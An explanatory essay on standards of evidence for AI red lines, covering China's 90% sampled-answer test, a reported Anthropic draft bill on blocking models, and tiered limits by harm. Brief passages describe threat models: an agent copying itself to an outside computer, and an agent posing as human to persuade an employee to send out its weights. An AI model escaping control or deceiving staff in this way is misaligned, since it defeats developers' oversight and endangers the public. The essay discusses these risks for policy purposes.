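The standard builds on a technical document from February 2024, which AGORA's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* reproduces in English. That document calls for a sample of at least 1,000 questions, and on a 1,000-question test a model can give up to 100 bad answers and still pass. A model that gives exactly 100 could have a true failure rate of almost 12%, at 95% confidence. To show with the same confidence that its true rate is below 10%, it could give no more than about 84. A model with a true failure rate of 11% has about a one in six chance of passing, so a provider that could repeat the test with new questions would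 probably pass within four attempts.

Even a perfect score would show only that the failure rate on such questions is below about 0.3%. If users asked a million of them a day, they could still get up to about 3,000 prohibited answers a day.

The 90% rule also combines very different risks. If the 1,000 questions covered all 31 risks equally, a model could fail every question about three of them and still pass, unless testers checked each risk separately. The standard also suggests using the bank of test questions to improve the model. If testers then draw from the same bank, a good score may show only that the model has learned those questions.

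Tech Jack Solutions, a compliance vendor, describes two further tests. In the first, testers sample 300 questions that a model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95% of them. In the second, they sample 300 legitimate questions, and the model may refuse at most 5%. Because of the second test, a provider cannot pass with a model that refuses everything.

For offensive or misleading answers, a pass rate is a target companies can meet and regulators can check. It would be far too weak a standard for help with a biological weapon, where one useful answer could contribute to many deaths.

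### Anthropic's draft bill

On 16 October 2026, Politico published a confidential draft of a federal AI safety bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that under the draft, independent evaluators would check developers' models and have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department about any imminent risk. Developers could pay the evaluators, as long as the payment did not depend on the result.

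The government could block a model only if the Commerce Department convinced a federal judge of several things:

- The risk is foreseeable and imminent.
- It involves death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage.
- It comes from a biological weapon, a cyberattack, or a model escaping its developer's control.
- No alternative to blocking the model could prevent the catastrophe, according to Novara Media's *Rogue AI Must Threaten 50 Lives Before Being Shut Down, Anthropic Suggests* (2026).

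The judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators (Hashim, 2026, *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*). The judge would also have to consider how a block would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the draft does not require the judge to consider the harm from leaving the model in use.

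This puts the burden of proof on the government, the reverse of what Russell wants. If an agent copied itself to an outside computer, the Commerce Department would still have to show that the copy was about to contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to $1 billion in damage. The developer would benefit if nobody understood the model well enough to predict what the copy would do. The government would also depend heavily on evaluators who, under the draft, could certify themselves. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that two members of Congress introduced in July, would instead require evaluators to meet standards.

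Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* says governments should be able to block or deter models that pose a "significant risk" of catastrophic harm. The draft is also narrower than this position, because a significant risk need not be imminent.

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied to the criticism in a statement quoted in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Cimino argued that the power to halt a model needs protection against abuse, but accepted that the bar "can't be so high that the power never gets used". He defended the casualty and damage thresholds by noting that they come directly from California law. In that law, SB 53, the thresholds help determine which risks a company must assess and disclose, while the draft would use them to decide when the government may act.

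Anthropic has reason to worry about abuse of government power. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered it to stop all foreign nationals from using two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Lawfare reports that Anthropic could not reliably sort users by nationality, so it withdrew both models for everyone within hours. According to the Cato Institute, the order followed evidence of a possible jailbreak that worked only in narrow circumstances. The government acted on limited evidence and without going to court.

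Mowshowitz would let the government block a model immediately and have a court review the decision soon afterwards. That would suit red lines where delay is dangerous. A temporary block could require only modest evidence and expire quickly, and the developer could then have to justify redeploying the model. Anthropic has said it will revise the draft's wording on state laws and is open to discussing the thresholds and the burden of proof.

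### The missed deadline

The Global Call for AI Red Lines urged governments to reach an international agreement by the end of 2026. As of 5 December they had not done so, and they are very unlikely to reach one with robust enforcement in the remaining weeks.

Governments had made some weaker commitments before the campaign began. At the Seoul AI summit in 2024, 27 countries and the EU agreed to identify risk thresholds that frontier systems should not cross without effective safeguards. They did not agree on the thresholds or on what evidence would show that a developer had respected them. The London experts discussed thresholds that would trigger a demand for a safety case, but The Future Society lists these as "yet to be defined". It also records the view that any universal red line on loss of control would first need coordination between the United States and China.

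### What each standard would do to present models

Companies that do the required work can release today's language models under any of the laws in force. A requirement for formal proof would probably prevent their release.

| Standard | Could a developer of a present language model meet it? |
|---|---|
| Formal proof for every red line | No |
| Proof that extinction risk is below 1 in 100 million a year | No |
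| "Reasonable assurance", in early drafts of SB 1047 | Perhaps, depending on how a court or regulator read it |
| "Reasonable care" and no "unreasonable risk", in the final SB 1047 | Probably, for most models |
| "Acceptable" risk, in the EU code | Yes, if the developer's own criteria allow it |
| 90% of sampled answers, in China | Yes, with ordinary safety training and testing |
| Disclosure, in SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Yes |
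| Anthropic's draft | Yes, unless the government persuades a court to block the model |

The article on the OECD's site says developers probably cannot prove that current language models will stay within a red line, partly because nobody can trace why a model gives a particular answer. It also argues that if researchers could fully analyse these models, they would probably find that the models do cross the lines, because developers train them to imitate people, who sometimes deceive others and try to preserve themselves.

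If that prediction is right, the problem is with the models, not the standard, and a weaker standard would let faulty products through. But it is still only a prediction. Air and colleagues' copying tests, for instance, do not confirm it, because the researchers told the models to replicate.

Opponents of strict rules agree that developers cannot supply a proof, and conclude that requiring one would amount to a ban. One argument the Caltech researchers made against SB 1047 was that guaranteeing every use is impossible. A ban would deprive people of tools they rely on, and if only some countries adopted it, companies could move their work elsewhere.

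Supporters see this impossibility as the reason to have the rule, because developers have much less reason to look for verifiable designs while they can sell systems that nobody can verify. Under the rule, developers who cannot prove compliance "must go back to the drawing board", in the words of the article on the OECD's site, and invest in designs that make verification possible.

The disagreement is largely about how dangerous present models are and how soon something safer could replace them. If AI carries a one in 1,000 yearly risk of human extinction, the expected toll is eight million deaths a year, and a long interruption would be easy to justify. If the risk is one in 100 million, the expected toll falls to 80, and the lost benefits could easily be greater. Nobody can measure the risk well enough to settle the matter. A legislature could reduce the benefits lost to a strict rule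 by announcing it years in advance, but people would remain exposed to the risk in the meantime.

The effect of requiring proof would also vary greatly between red lines. A developer might be able to verify the software around a model and so prove that the model can't copy itself, but requiring proof that a model won't give weapons advice would keep general-purpose chatbots off the market.

### Matching the evidence to the harm

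One compromise is to vary the standard of evidence. Developers would supply proof where engineers can specify the forbidden behaviour exactly, meet numerical limits for catastrophic outcomes, and use ordinary tests for everything else. Similarly, aviation regulators already require far more checks on software whose failure could destroy an aircraft than on cabin entertainment software.

The table applies this idea to four red lines, with invented limits.

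| Red line | Evidence | Possible requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised copying | Proof about the surrounding software, and a safety case for what the proof omits | No connection outside an approved list, and at most a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of escape |
| Help with a biological weapon | A safety case with a numerical limit | At most a 1 in 100,000 yearly chance of contributing to a mass-casualty attack |
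| Posing as a human | Ordinary tests | At most one violation in 1,000 conversations |
| Defamation | Ordinary tests, with damages in court afterwards | At most one false and damaging statement in 10,000 answers about real people |

A regulator would need a consistent way to make the limits stricter as the harm grows. Suppose it tolerates a one in 1,000 yearly chance of an accident that kills 50 people, or 0.05 expected deaths a year. If it held expected deaths constant, the yearly limit for an accident that killed 5,000 people would be one in 100,000. For human extinction, which would kill eight billion people, the limit would be one in 160 billion, 1,600 times stricter than Russell's. The regulator could reasonably choose a different scale, but it should be able to explain its choice.

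The main weakness of this compromise is that some catastrophic harms are also hard to specify. Help with a biological weapon would therefore get a numerical limit that no feasible amount of testing could confirm directly. The regulator would have to assess an argument about how often dangerous requests arrive, how often the safeguards fail and how much the answers would help. To avoid false precision, the regulator could require pessimistic values for anything the developer cannot measure. It could also cap how reliable it assumes any AI-based safeguard to be, as British nuclear regulators do for software.

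Mild violations can also lead to severe ones. An agent that poses as a human colleague in a chat usually does little damage, but it might use the same deception to persuade an employee to send out its weights. A regulator that tested only for average rates of deception could miss this risk. A safety case that an agent won't copy itself would therefore have to include deception as one route to escape, and hold such deception to the stricter limit set for copying.

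Unclear definitions need not delay every test. The article on the OECD's site suggests identifying definitely acceptable and definitely unacceptable behaviour, then using case studies to narrow the grey area between them. Under a red line on weapons advice, for example, a model could explain how vaccines work but not give an unauthorised user detailed instructions for making a pathogen more contagious. Regulators could require tests of such clear cases now and add harder ones as experts agree on them.
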